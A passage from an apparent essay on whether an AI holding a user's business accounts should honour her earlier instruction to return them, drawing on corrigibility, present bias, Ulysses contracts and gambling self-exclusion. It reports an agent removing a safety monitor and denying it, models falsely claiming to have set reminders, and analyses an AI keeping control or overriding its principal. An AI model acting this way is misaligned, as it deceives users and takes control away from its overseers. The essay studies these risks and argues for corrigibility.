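| Past-favouring | Commands from a chosen time in the past come first | Anna gets her accounts back if that time is in January | Usually, but not if the chosen time is too remote |
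| Time-neutral | Every command has equal weight | One command against one, so Anna has to ask twice | No |
| Reverse | Each command outranks all later ones | Anna gets her accounts back whatever she says | No |

The time-neutral agent makes it hard for Anna to change her mind, although it seems the most accommodating because she can get her way by repeating herself. Someone who has ordered apples for 364 days and then wants oranges because the price of apples has soared would have to order oranges 364 times to get them. In August, after 26 requests to carry on, Anna would likewise have to ask for her accounts 26 times to get them back.

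Whether a past-favouring agent is corrigible depends on whether the time it favours moves forward. If it always gives priority to what its principal said a week ago, today's correction will take priority next week, so the agent is much like a delayed one. If it permanently gives priority to what Anna said one January morning, no later command on the same subject can override that instruction. A handback instruction that outranks every later message would make the AI an agent of this fixed kind, at least for the accounts.

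A corrigible AI can take a week to act on a new command, or give some weight to an old one, as long as the later command eventually prevails when the two conflict. OpenAI's rule that the latest message prevails immediately is one of several acceptable arrangements.

It is still an open question whether a principal can command a corrigible AI to ignore her future commands. If the AI obeys, it stops accepting correction and may become incorrigible, but if it refuses, it disregards a command from the person it is supposed to serve. It seems to matter whether the command tells the AI to keep control or to give it up. If Anna told an AI to keep control of her accounts until June and ignore any request to return them, it would be holding on to power against her later wishes, which corrigibility should prevent. If she told it to return the accounts and ignore any request to keep them, it would be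 giving up power, and she could still shut it down.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, has written a rulebook for its models, which it published in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Suppose a company's rulebook put human control first and told an AI to fail at a task rather than work around a restriction. If Anna's bank permissions for the AI expired on 1 March, the AI would leave a supplier unpaid rather than find another way into the account. But when Anna wants to extend the arrangement, "human control" could mean either doing what she says or giving her the accounts.

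### Whether a model can keep a date at all

A published rule only describes how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has tested its models on prompts covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text-only conversations, and the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. These rates cover far more than the ranking of instructions, and they predate the GPT-6 models. The tests also left out assistants that act through tools, so they provide little evidence about one that runs a firm's finances for two months.

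OpenAI still acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin reports that, a week before the October 2026 update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Anna's AI may also no longer have her January instruction. OpenAI explains in the October 2025 version of the Spec that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, so the system shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant information. The user may not know this has happened or which parts the model can still see. An instruction from early January could easily be gone by March, and the AI then couldn't weigh Anna's request against it or remind her of what she said.

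Saving the instruction in a file only partly solves the problem. By default, the model must treat text from files and tools as information rather than as commands. This protects users from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, but it could also strip the authority from a note Anna wrote to her own AI. She would have to tell the AI in an ordinary message to follow the file, and even then her later message could override it.

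The AI must also be running on 1 March. Many chatbots do nothing between messages, so one that promises to remind someone tomorrow may have no way to do it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises to act later that the assistant could not keep with its tools and setup. They gave models 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent, reporting when a task had finished or remembering an allergy for next time. They varied the tools available, adding a scheduler in one setup, a memory in another and a way to contact human staff in a third.

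The main experiment used four fairly small models that anyone can download. With no tools and no information about their own limits, the models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. In 37.2 per cent, the response contained a promise of something that could not happen, and in 8.7 per cent it contained a false claim to have done something, such as setting a reminder. Failure rates for individual models ranged from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent.

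GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses. It usually said it could not do what the user wanted, or told the user how to arrange it without its help, and it never falsely claimed to have finished an action. The comparison is not quite even because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own.

With a scheduler, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8 per cent, but some still promised a later action without scheduling it. Leaving out replies that mainly asked for details such as the time, Tang and colleagues found this in 7.6 per cent of the small models' commitments that needed a scheduled task, and in 1.2 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. When the small models had a tool for saving information, they said they had saved a preference without using the tool in 10.4 per cent of their responses.

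The researchers tried three remedies on the small models. The first was to tell the model what it could and could not do between messages. The second was to add firm instructions to use the right tool or admit that it could not help. The third was to check each finished reply and have the model rewrite it if it contained a false promise.

| Remedy | Change in failures with no tools | Change in failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
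|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting worked best. It never scheduled the action, but it replaced a false promise with an honest statement that the model had not arranged it. That would still help Anna, who could put 1 March in her own calendar if she knew the AI would not keep track of the date.

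The 45.9 per cent failure rate may be too high. The automatic checker sometimes counted an honest refusal or a question as a failure, and Tang and colleagues put the lower bound at 31.5 per cent. They also wrote about half of the requests themselves, and the failure rate was 26.2 per cent on requests that came from real commands to voice assistants.

In other respects the test was easier than Anna's case. It covered a single exchange and checked only whether the model used a suitable tool, so a reminder set for 1 May instead of 1 March would have passed. The researchers cite two other benchmarks from 2026, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which test whether an agent later acts on something it meant to do. Both assume the agent is still running when the time comes to act.

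In January, Anna should check that the handover task is scheduled for 1 March, instead of relying on the AI's reply that it will hand everything back that day. She could also set the bank permissions to expire on that date, which would cut off the AI's access even if it had no record of the conversation.

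## What the AI can do when asked to postpone the return

Suppose the scheduled task runs on 1 March, and Anna's AI has both her January instruction and her request for another week. Besides simply obeying or refusing her, it can do several things, listed here from mildest to firmest.

| Response | What the AI does | What Anna must do to get her week |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Carries on | Send the message |
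| Comply and record it | Carries on and saves the request next to the January instruction | Send the message |
| Remind her | Shows her what she wrote in January, then carries on if she still wants it to | Read it and confirm |
| Ask what has changed | Waits for an explanation before carrying on | Explain |
| Return part | Gives back some of the control and keeps the rest | Take on part of the job |
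| Refuse | Gives everything back | Find someone else to do it |

Anna would be better off choosing one of these options in January. *Who Decides the Trade-off?* (Yamazaki, 2026) argues that when an agent can't satisfy all its constraints, current systems leave the choice to the model's random sampling, so nobody can predict or audit it. Without a rule, Anna's AI might refuse a postponement on Monday and grant the same request on Tuesday, for no reason anyone could find.

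### From agreeing to refusing

Plain compliance suits informed Anna, whose bookkeeper has resigned. Its drawback is that the AI treats the tenth request exactly like the first.

A record of ten earlier requests is good evidence that naive Anna's "next week" can't be relied on, but the AI has to save it. Tang and colleagues call an assistant's promise anchored only if the assistant uses the necessary tool in the same turn, for example by writing to its memory or scheduling a task. They count promises that depend on the user's next message separately, because that message restarts the assistant. The AI needs only a saved record to show Anna her tally the next time she asks, but to return the accounts on 8 March it also needs a new scheduled task, because otherwise nothing would prompt it to end the extra week.

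A reminder takes a minute to read. Even when she is tired, Anna remembers why she chose the date, but the reminder may still embarrass her into doing the job or draw her attention to the 2 hours that each week of delay adds to the year-end work.

Returning part of the control can give Anna back what matters most but make her less likely to take back the rest. Suppose she starts approving every large payment herself. Setting this up takes 1 of the 10 hours, and because she then knows about the large payments, each further week adds only 1 hour to the year-end work instead of 2. With a β of 0.8, she does this part at once, because putting it off for a week would feel like 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 hours. But the other 9 hours are now easier to put off. Waiting a week feels like 0.8 × 10, or 8 hours, compared with 9 for finishing the job today. Delay now looks better by 1 hour, up from 0.4 hours before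 the partial return.

### Schrage's agent charter

Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, an MIT working paper of August 2026, makes the most detailed proposal for asking what has changed. It opens with a chief financial officer who works through seventeen recommendations from an AI agent after midnight, approves nearly all of them, and goes to bed. Schrage asks whether the officer approved them as the strategist who set the quarter's priorities or as someone exhausted who wanted an empty queue. Schrage worries about a loyal agent that serves whichever version of the person is typing, whereas economists who study delegation usually worry about disloyal agents.

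His remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the person writes for the agent. In his sample, the CFO forbids the agent to treat "my latest instruction as automatically superior" to commitments the CFO made deliberately. If a request conflicts with such a commitment, the agent should:

1. Show the earlier commitment, the action now proposed, the relevant evidence and the cost of going ahead or reconsidering.
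2. Ask which of four things has changed: an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off. For an important decision, it should not just ask the CFO to confirm.
3. Point it out if nothing has changed.
4. Record the departure and how it turned out, so that the CFO can learn which second thoughts tend to be good ones.

Schrage gives the example of an agent that manages supplier contracts and must flag any renewal over 5 per cent. At 11 pm, the CFO who set that limit tells it to push one through anyway. The agent logs the conflict and shows it to the CFO instead of complying or refusing.

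In Schrage's view, the charter has authority because the person wrote it after reflection, at a distance from temptation, and willing to be judged by the results. Schrage doesn't claim that the self who writes the charter is the real one. Franklin-Hall would ask instead whether Anna still holds the values behind it.

The four categories work well for two of the three Annas. Informed Anna can say that an assumption has changed, because she was counting on her bookkeeper. Converted Anna can say that her success criterion has changed, because she no longer measures herself by how well she knows the ledgers. The categories don't work well for Tired Anna, because present bias lets her say truthfully that the trade-off has changed.

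The AI might do better to ask Anna what will be different on 8 March. Informed Anna expects to have a new bookkeeper by then. Converted Anna expects no difference, which suggests that she should ask for a new arrangement rather than a week's delay. Tired Anna will probably say that she'll have more energy, and the AI can then show her how often she has said that before.

The AI can leave a renewal until morning, but it must decide on 2 March whether to pay Anna's suppliers. If it keeps paying them while it waits for her explanation, she can get her week's extension by not replying. A device Schrage calls Reflective Escrow would prevent this. The agent finishes the work but withholds it until the person revises the request in at least one of the four respects, and rewording it is not enough. Anna's AI could prepare the March payments but release none of them until she had answered.

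Schrage writes that "a revision that costs nothing to fake was never a commitment at all", but Anna can now get a chatbot to invent a changed assumption in seconds. He also suggests a second agent to argue against self-serving interpretations. That agent might catch a careless excuse but would struggle with a well-written one.

Even if Anna admits that nothing has changed, she can still have the extra week. The CFO's charter allows the CFO to reverse earlier decisions, as long as the reversal is deliberate. It makes Anna stop and think without binding her as the crew bound Odysseus. Schrage reports no trial of the idea. He predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberation will drift from their commitments while feeling more satisfied and productive. He also concedes that many people may prefer agents that just do what they are asked, and thinks charters are worthwhile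 only for consequential decisions.

### When an AI holds on to a past self

Schrage is just as worried about the opposite mistake. An AI might serve a person's stated preferences perfectly and still go wrong, because they reflect what she wanted at one time and she keeps changing. An AI that holds her to those preferences stops her from becoming anyone she had not already committed to being. It would be doing this on a small scale if it held Anna, after her conversion, to the idea of a good owner she had in January.

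Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines the same difficulty in AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and gives advice that narrows the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian, staying with a generous host, asks whether to eat the meat dish. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian again, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be.

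Lang calls the adviser's dilemma the anchoring problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and stick to the values the person started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever she says now. The right choice depends on why she disowns her earlier goal. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them but deny it because they are hard to live up to. Her wording is a clue. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding, and "I no longer want that" suggests a change, but someone who is only giving in to temptation can say either. Lang is particularly suspicious of the step from "I find this too hard" to "this asks too much of people".

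Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together, each giving reasons that the other can question. If the user says her values have changed, she bears a burden of proof, which is heavier when the change is sudden, large and poorly explained. She only has to show that she really holds the new values, not defend them. Her feelings are also evidence. Unease about betraying her principles suggests a lapse, while feeling like a stranger to the old goal suggests a real change. Neither feeling is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, though he is right to help him.

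The adviser has no veto. When the evidence is unclear, it leaves its models unchanged and waits to learn more, while the vegetarian eats what she likes. Anna's AI can't wait as harmlessly, because it controls the accounts as well as having an opinion about them. If it returns them because her explanation doesn't convince it, it has in effect vetoed her request. An AI that took Lang's limit seriously would press Anna for her reasons and then postpone the return by a week, as she asked.

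Even the conversation carries a risk, because people tend to trust machines too much, and Lang notes that this may extend to what a machine tells them about their own values. If the AI tells converted Anna that she is only tired, she may believe it and go back to bookkeeping she no longer cares about. Lang suggests that the AI stick to factual statements by default, worded with as little bias as possible. It could show Anna her January note and the number of requests she has made, and let her decide what they mean.

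### The case for refusing

Anna might want more than a conversation. In January she could tell the AI to return the accounts on 1 March, warn it that she will probably ask for another week because of the launch, and instruct it to refuse.

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) asked what we should do if we promise to frustrate someone's later wishes and he then releases us from the promise. He began with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down so that the ship's blacksmith can burn the stump to save his life. Ahab understands what they are about to do and begs them not to. Schelling assumed that everyone would side with the sailors.

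He had thought that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he came to doubt what that would prove, since he was saying it with no hot iron in front of him. The same doubt applies to Anna. She has to do the ten hours of ledger work in March, but she set the date in January, when she had no ledgers to do that day, and if she thanks the AI at year-end, the work will already be over.

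One argument for refusing is that Anna predicted this request in January, so the AI learns nothing new when she makes it while tired.

However, a person can predict that they will make a request without predicting why. Schelling imagines a smoker who arranges to lose money if anyone sees him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Anna likewise did not foresee that her bookkeeper would resign. Schelling also considers someone who has agreed to be locked up until he loses weight or sobers up. If he screams to be let out, Schelling's solution is that somebody must find out why, and may ignore him only if he wants cigarettes or food. An AI with a firm instruction to refuse should therefore still ask Anna why she wants the week.

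*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* gives foresight even less weight. It argues that a woman's clear choices during labour should supersede her birth plan, even though women write these plans partly because they expect labour to affect their ability to make and communicate decisions. If that is right when labour has reduced a woman's capacity to decide, foresight can hardly justify overriding Anna, whose capacity is intact.

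The better argument is that the AI stops exercising power when it refuses to postpone the return. Staff who enforce the contracts discussed in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* exercise power by detaining a patient who resists. Schelling points out that an American weight-loss resort could not legally hold a guest who asked to leave, whatever the guest had signed on arrival. Anna's AI does not hold her. Its refusal is more like a hotel's refusal to extend a booking, which a guest can object to without having lost any freedom.

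The hotel comparison works only if Anna can manage on her own when the AI stops, because a helper who leaves at the wrong moment can do a lot of harm.

### What could go wrong with a refusal

Suppose wages are due on 2 March and Anna has not yet looked at the payroll. If the AI stops all work on 1 March, her staff could be paid late because she was reluctant to take back control. The AI can instead give up its power to decide on that date but still prepare each payment and send it once Anna approves. It can also complete anything she approved before then. Anna should list these tasks in January and give each one an end date, because otherwise the remaining work will become the extension she asked for.

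Some Swedish hospitals have a similar exception. A woman who has asked for a caesarean can sometimes get a "birth contract", under which she agrees to start a vaginal birth but can switch to a caesarean during the delivery. *Guideline documents on caesarean section on maternal request in Sweden* quotes one guideline under which staff should honour the contract as far as medical safety allows. If they cannot follow it, they should explain why to the woman. Anna's AI could likewise keep the payroll running for a few days and tell her exactly why.

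A refusal may also achieve nothing, because Anna can give the accounts to another AI that afternoon. But it can still work if connecting a new AI takes her longer than the 24 minutes she feels she gains by waiting a week, because then she will do the ledgers. As switching gets easier, this protection will disappear. However, being able to switch also helps make a refusal tolerable, because it gives Anna a way out if the date was a mistake.

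Competition also makes this harder, since a supplier gains little by selling an AI that refuses its own customers' requests. Schelling mentions that a guest at the weight-loss resort could agree to pay only if the resort succeeded in keeping him. Anna could likewise hold back part of the supplier's fee and pay it only if she gets the accounts on time.

The January instruction may also be forged, out of date or not really Anna's idea. A forger would probably want the AI to hand the accounts to someone else, so the AI should return them only to an owner whose identity it verified at the start. The 1 March message could also be forged, perhaps by someone who profits from the AI's payments, in which case refusing to postpone would protect Anna.

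The AI could guard against an out-of-date instruction by asking Anna in mid-February, before present bias sets in, whether the date still stands. If she says then that the launch has moved to April, the AI can take that more seriously than if she says so on the day of the return.

An instruction that someone pressured Anna into giving is harder to detect. Schelling thought coercion was the most worrying danger of letting people bind themselves. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. Employers, spouses and courts can demand a binding promise once they know people can make one. Schrage's rule for companies is that employees write their own charters. The employer may check that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible, but may not dictate its contents.

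If Anna's investor insisted on the March date, the AI would be enforcing the investor's wishes in her name by holding Anna to it. The investor may have a good reason for the date, but should then put it in a contract and enforce it openly. The AI often can't tell whose idea the date was. If Anna says she never wanted it, the AI has a good reason to stop treating the instruction as self-binding.

The objection that should worry AI developers most is that an AI that learns to refuse such requests could learn to discount other instructions too. To refuse tired Anna for the sake of her better self, it must conclude that the person typing does not speak for the real Anna. It could reach the same conclusion when she fires it, sells the firm or tells it to stop a payment. Schelling lists states in which we may discount what people say, including drowsiness, exhilaration, anger, infatuation, panic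 and absorption in a puzzle. An AI that learned the whole list could find an excuse to ignore almost any instruction. Schelling also warns that whoever judges such cases is not impartial. He notes that he writes only when he is awake, so nobody speaks for the self that would rather stay in bed.

Some evidence suggests that firmness carries over, at least within a conversation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents under pressure to break a rule. In one set-up, a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order 25 per cent of the time if it had faced no pressure in the previous turn, and 95 per cent of the time if it had just resisted a manager's verbal pressure. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, since the second figure includes only runs in which the model had already resisted once. The researchers also wanted the model to be firm in that test, and nobody has shown that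 refusing a postponement would make a model refuse unrelated orders.

Someone who thinks the AI should refuse can reply that it doesn't need a theory of Anna's better self. It only has to follow a rule she wrote, which names a date and describes the requests to ignore. This helps, but the AI must still judge whether a new message fits the description. It is safer to put the restraint outside the AI, for example by using bank permissions that expire. The AI can then be willing to obey Anna but unable to continue until she renews them. She has to go to the same trouble whether she is well informed or just tired, but nobody has to train a model to overrule its principal.

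### Telling the AI to keep control

Suppose instead that in January Anna tells the AI to keep control of the accounts until 1 June, even if she asks for it back sooner. She may have a sensible reason, such as fearing that she will spend the firm's tax reserve on the launch. Schelling imagined a similar arrangement, in which a person authorises a guardian to control his bank account and car keys.

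Both instructions tell the AI to follow Anna's January decision over what she wants later, and an argument for the authority of that decision could support either instruction. The important difference between them is what happens if something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | "Return control even if I object" | "Keep control even if I object" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chose the wrong date | She can delegate again | She has to wait until June |
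| The AI is making mistakes | They stop on 1 March | They continue, and the AI ignores her when she tries to take over |
| The AI misjudges her reasons | She does ten hours of work | She loses control of her money |
| Someone forged the instruction | She gets her accounts back unexpectedly | She is locked out of them |

The second row matters most. Suppose that in April Anna notices that the AI has twice paid a fraudulent supplier, and demands her accounts back. Her demand looks like the request she told it to ignore. The AI could make an exception for genuine complaints, but it would then have to judge complaints about its own judgement, and the worse its judgement is, the less Anna can rely on the exception. A handback instruction does not have this problem, because even a badly flawed AI does less damage once it loses access to the accounts. Researchers who want corrigible AI should therefore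 be much more willing to accept a binding instruction to give up control than one to keep it.

Schelling also warns that the wrong self may act first. If people could legally bind themselves, Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion that turns him into Hyde. Anna is most likely to write "keep the accounts and don't let me have them back" on 1 March, when she is tired and has ten hours of ledgers in front of her. A supplier that charges by the month would have a financial incentive to offer her that wording.

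Agency law also weighs against the reverse instruction, since a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority even after calling it irrevocable. Lang similarly argues that a user cannot coherently use a personalised adviser to submit to a dictatorial AI that disregards her own perspective, for much the same reason that Mill thought people could not sell themselves into slavery. AI companies have begun to write related limits into their rules. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's draft code bars its models from resisting shutdown. Such a rule would soon apply to an AI that kept control of Anna's accounts against her will, because she would likely try to shut it down next.

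People may also be more willing to begin if they are sure they can stop. According to one of the Swedish guidelines, some women find the promise that they can cancel "absolutely decisive" for whether they dare to attempt a vaginal birth. Anna may be willing to give an AI her accounts in January only because she knows she can have them back in February.

Anna may worry that she will meddle with the accounts. When she asks for them back, the AI can remind her about the tax reserve and ask what has changed, but if she still wants them, it should return them.

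It is not always clear whether an instruction returns control to Anna. If her January instruction gives the accounts to her business partner, the AI gives up power on 1 March but Anna doesn't get it. And an AI that could choose when to stop paying her suppliers would have power over her, even though stopping looks like giving up control. A handback instruction is safe to enforce only if it returns control to Anna and she, not the AI, chose the date.

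## Notice periods for changing the date

Anna can restrain herself with a notice period, without asking the AI to judge her reasons or refuse her outright. In January she could tell it that she may move the return date at any time, for any reason or none, but that a postponement takes effect only a week after she asks for it. To keep the AI in control past 1 March without a break, she would have to ask by 22 February.

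On 22 February, as in January, both possible handover dates are still in the future, so Anna compares 0.8 × 10 with 0.8 × 12 and keeps the date. On 1 March she would compare 10 with 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and postpone.

In general, Anna asks for the extra week only if β(c + L) < βc. The βs cancel, leaving c + L < c, which is never true if the delay causes her any loss. The result is the same whether β is 0.8 or 0.55, so neither Anna nor the AI has to know how present-biased she is.

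A principal with a real reason to change the date can still do so if she asks in time. Suppose Anna learns on 20 February that her bookkeeper is leaving and that a replacement starts on 8 March. Taking the accounts back on 1 March would now take her 16 hours, while waiting a week would reduce that to 12. She weighs these as 12.8 and 9.6, so she asks for a one-week delay, and the AI grants it without asking why.

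### The wait has to outlast the urge

This calculation assumes that Anna's reluctance appears all at once on the day. If she already dreads the ledgers on 22 February, a week's notice may be too short.

In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson uses β and δ as a convenient approximation of a smoother curve, which psychologists first fitted to animal behaviour. The weight of a future event on that curve falls quickly at first and then more slowly. One version gives a burden t weeks away a weight of 1/(1 + t/4). This matches Anna's 0.8 at one week but keeps falling, to 0.67 at two weeks and 0.57 at three. With a week's notice, she compares 0.8 × 10 with 0.67 × 12. Both come to 8, so she has no preference. With two weeks' notice, she compares 6.7 with 6.9 and narrowly prefers to keep the date.

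Experiments suggest that the urge can be very short. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) describes one by McClure and colleagues in which people favoured an immediate reward over one ten minutes later, but showed no detectable bias when every reward was at least ten minutes away. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) compared choices about work lasting 30 to 50 minutes, some made two days ahead and others when the work was imminent. It found far more present bias when the consequence was certain, as it is with Anna's ledgers. But nobody in these studies faced ten hours of bookkeeping, which could easily weigh on a person for more than a day or two beforehand.

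### Taking the accounts back for a minute

The rule also fails if it covers only postponements. The AI could return the accounts on 1 March, and Anna could hand them over again a minute later without having opened a ledger. She would then get the extra week without waiting.

Laibson's paper shows how much damage such a gap can do. The people in his model keep some of their wealth in an asset that they can sell only by starting the sale one period ahead. The delay acts as a notice period and stops them from spending that wealth on impulse. Laibson then lets them borrow against the asset instantly. He proves that the economy behaves exactly as if the asset did not exist, although the rule about selling it hasn't changed. With a β of 0.6, a typical person would need a payment worth 9 per cent of annual output to accept instant credit, compared with 1.6 per cent at a β of 0.8.

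Anna therefore also has to wait a week whenever she wants to delegate the accounts again. If she asks on 1 March, the AI can take over on 8 March, and until then she has to run them herself.

Even this may not work if little happens that week, because she could leave the ledgers shut until the AI comes back. The notice period should include at least one job she can't skip, such as paying wages on 2 March.

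### Beeminder's week

Beeminder, a service for people who struggle to keep to their goals, has used a notice period for more than ten years. Users commit to steady progress and forfeit money if they fall behind. According to Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?*, any change that makes a goal easier takes effect only after seven days. ("Akrasia" means acting against your own better judgement.) The delay applies to slower targets, breaks, quitting and lowering the amount of money at stake, but users can change a deadline's time of day without waiting.

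The founders say they chose a week partly because of a study of online grocery shopping, in which people bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables for delivery the next day than for delivery the next week. They also relied on "raw guesswork" and the convenience of a unit that everyone understands, and they say that years of experience have since supported the choice. The study suggests that a week's delay is long enough to reduce temptation when people buy groceries, but it doesn't show that three days would be too few or that a week is enough for ledgers.

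Struggling users rarely request an easier goal every week just in case, and Beeminder explained why when it introduced the delay. They want relief today, which the delay rules out, and they always expect to be back on track by next week. Naive Anna would likewise see no reason to ask on 22 February, because she expects to do the handover on time. By the time she wants the extra week, it is too late to ask. Her poor self-knowledge causes most of the delay to the handover when she can postpone on the day, but it does no harm under a notice period.

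Beeminder points out that users who are more than a week ahead of their goal can quit and stop working immediately, because their lead lasts until the change takes effect. Building that lead takes them a week's work, but Anna could create one in a minute on 1 March by approving every payment due before 8 March. Her rule should therefore also stop her from approving payments in bulk.

### Gambling limits and self-exclusion

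Customers of British gambling sites can limit how much they deposit in a day, a week or a month. Under the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a site must apply a lower limit immediately, unless its systems fail. Before applying a higher limit, the site must wait at least 24 hours and then have the customer confirm the request again. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, a study of German slots players, describes this pattern of quick decreases and slow increases as typical of online gambling.

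In the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, some respondents wanted a wait longer than 24 hours. The Commission decided against it because customers might then remove their limits or never set any. Anna might react the same way to a rule requiring three months' notice.

Respondents also pointed out that a customer could avoid the wait by setting a new limit for a different period, such as a generous monthly limit in place of a strict weekly one. The Commission has closed this gambling version of the re-delegation gap by treating the replacement or removal of a limit as an increase if it would let the customer deposit more, and by applying the strictest limit until the wait is over.

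Gamstop, a free service that blocks people from all online gambling companies licensed in Great Britain, doesn't let users leave early. Under its *Terms of Use*, as updated in May 2026, they choose a block of six months, one year or five years. When that period ends, the block stays in place for up to seven more years unless they ask Gamstop to remove it and wait at least another 24 hours. Users who choose automatic renewal can switch it off only in the last six months of each five-year period, and anyone who forgets stays blocked for five more years. These rules may suit someone with a gambling addiction, but they would be absurd for bookkeeping. Anna could still copy the rule that doing nothing leaves the restriction in place. Once the AI has returned her accounts, it should take them again only if she asks.

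### Whether waiting changes what people do

Many gamblers loosen their limits despite the rules. *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) examined a year of records for 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites. About 16 per cent used a deposit limit, and the most common change to a limit was an increase. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* reports a randomised trial of messages that encouraged customers to set a limit. Of the 1,225 customers who set one, 399 (about a third) later raised or removed it. These customers also lost more money than those who never set a limit, perhaps because heavier gamblers are more likely to hit their limits.

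Neither study compared shorter waits with longer ones. Heirene and colleagues still recommend longer delays, with the option to cancel the change at any point during the wait. But a gambler interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* found a long wait easy to get through: "You've just got to sit out three weeks". In German focus groups for *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, one participant compared a 24-hour ban to an emergency brake, while others thought a day was too short to regain control. The Behavioural Insights Team (2024) said there was minimal evidence on newer features such as personalised cooling-off periods.

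The figures for Gamstop look better. Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025) reports that 75 per cent of users in a 2024 evaluation by the research company Ipsos no longer gambled online. The reported figures include no comparison group, though, and people who sign up for Gamstop already want to stop. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) reports that about 8 per cent of users had bet with unlicensed operators, some of which advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) notes that many gamblers in Sweden also get around their own exclusion, typically by using foreign sites.

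Anna could avoid the notice period by switching to another supplier's AI, much as a gambler can avoid Gamstop by using an unlicensed casino. Gamstop limits such workarounds by covering every licensed company, and her bank could do much the same by making any AI wait a week for access to her accounts. Ordinary assistants follow the user's latest message, so she could also cancel the notice period with one sentence. A delay at the bank would solve that problem too.

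The best evidence for waiting comes from three experiments by Imas and colleagues. In the first, 122 people online divided a dull task, counting zeros in tables, between two one-hour work periods. They could do 40 tables in the first period, but in most of the choices, postponing them meant doing more, up to 60 in the second. Some people chose as soon as they learned the terms. Others waited an hour before choosing, and they assigned 17 per cent more tables to the first period. They chose to do everything early 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who chose immediately. A laboratory version with 72 people produced a 14 per cent increase.

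Waiting by itself did not help. People who waited the hour without knowing the terms chose much as if they had not waited, so the benefit seems to come from having time to think about the particular decision.

The third experiment took place at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour that gained another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When they could use the coupon at once, 25 per cent cashed it in for a single bag, compared with 9 per cent when they had to wait a day before they could use it. The researchers accept that the cost of another trip to the shop, or doubts about whether the shop would honour the coupon later, may explain part of the gap.

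These results support waiting periods but complicate the explanation in terms of β. In the standard model, an hour to think should make no difference if people still choose just before the work begins. Choosing an hour ahead should help, because the work is then in the future. The online experiment also had a fourth group choose an hour in advance, with no time to think first. The effect was about a quarter as large as that of waiting, and too small to distinguish from zero.

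Anna's rule makes her choose in advance, so on this evidence the week's notice might help less than calculated. She can improve the rule by adding time to think. On 15 February, a week before she has to decide, the AI could show her what the handover involves and how much work a delay would add.

Imas and colleagues did not test how long a wait should be or whether it loses its effect with repeated use. The effect of repetition matters for someone who might otherwise ask 26 times.

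### Earlier at once, later after a wait

Anna's rule can use the gambling pattern, because getting her accounts back early is as safe as lowering a deposit limit.

| Anna asks the AI to | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Return the accounts sooner | At once |
| Return them later | After a week |
| Take them again after the return | After a week |
| Lengthen the notice period | At once |
| Shorten the notice period | After a week |

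Without the last row, Anna could cut the notice period to zero on 1 March and then ask for another week.

An AI that follows these rules remains corrigible, because it delays only an instruction to keep control, never an instruction to give it up. It also treats all three versions of Anna alike. Converted Anna can have the AI keep the books permanently if she gives a week's notice, and nobody has to decide whether her values have really changed.

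The second confirmation in the British gambling rules would not help her, though. A gambler's urge to raise a limit may pass by the next day, but Anna's reluctance is strongest on the return date, when she would have to confirm a request made on 22 February.

The right to cancel creates a similar weakness. Cancelling a postponement makes the return earlier, so it takes effect at once. On 22 February, Anna could ask for an extra week as a precaution, planning to cancel it if she feels up to the job on 1 March. On 1 March she would face the same choice between 10 and 9.6 that the notice period was supposed to remove. Beeminder's experience suggests that few people who are struggling plan this far ahead, but an AI that keeps reminding Anna of the deadline could teach her to do it.

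### Choosing the length

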